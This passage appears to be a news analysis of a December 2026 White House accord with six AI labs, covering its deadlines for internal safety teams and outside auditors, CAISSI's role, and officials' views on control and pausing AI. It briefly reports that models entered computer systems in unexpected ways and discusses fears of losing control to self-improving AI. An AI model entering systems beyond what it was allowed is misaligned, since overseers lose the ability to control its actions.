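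The AP compares CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. CAISSI cannot set binding standards, so publication was one of its few ways to influence a developer. The move could still give it another kind of influence. Reuters reports that the center now has a role in the framework for testing models before release, even though Trump did not mention it in the June order.

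### Deadlines for the accord

The accord originally had no dates, and in November the AP noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. On December 3, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on a schedule. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
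|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These are short deadlines for large companies, but most concern setting up the system rather than using it. The board meeting is only an aim, and, as Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company meets a low standard it set itself.

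In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House addressed the summer's accidents. It said the controls should "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". The administration was therefore asking companies to watch for misbehavior by their own models, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had asked CAISI to look for hidden malicious behavior only in foreign ones.

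### Officials on control, speed and slowing down

Trump's public remarks about AI in late 2026 were very enthusiastic and occasionally cautious. On the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution. He was predicting the size of the change, but the comparison doesn't show whether he expected AI's effects to arrive in two years or thirty, because the Industrial Revolution lasted for generations.

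Giella reports that on December 4, while explaining why he preferred his new term, he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that". This comes closer to the idea of losing control than his complaints about regulation in May. But it was an aside, and he did not say what might go wrong or what being careful would involve.

Trump's position on slowing development was more consistent. In May he dropped the first version of the testing order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The accord asked companies to monitor and audit their models, but not to train fewer of them. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's leading advocate of slower frontier development, still signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders took the opposite position to Trump's in early December, when he called AI a "national emergency"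 and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

Vance's seat on the task force gives him more influence over such questions than he had in May 2025, when he said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI. Joining the group doesn't show that he has changed his mind.

The White House said on December 3 that the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" of recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. The assessment was that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government would have reason to reassure banks and the public whether it expected slow or rapid progress, and the word "immediate" does not rule out a threat from what the next models might find.

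Officials were still worried about hackers, weapons and China, as they had been in the spring, but now they also wanted to stop models from entering systems where they did not belong. This is a concern about control, but it doesn't require believing in a fast takeoff, because a model can break into the wrong computer even if AI progress stops.

Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, one of the accord's signatories, warned that superintelligence was coming soon and wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". The accord could help with that danger if companies monitored AI's ability to automate AI research, but it leaves them to write their own standards.
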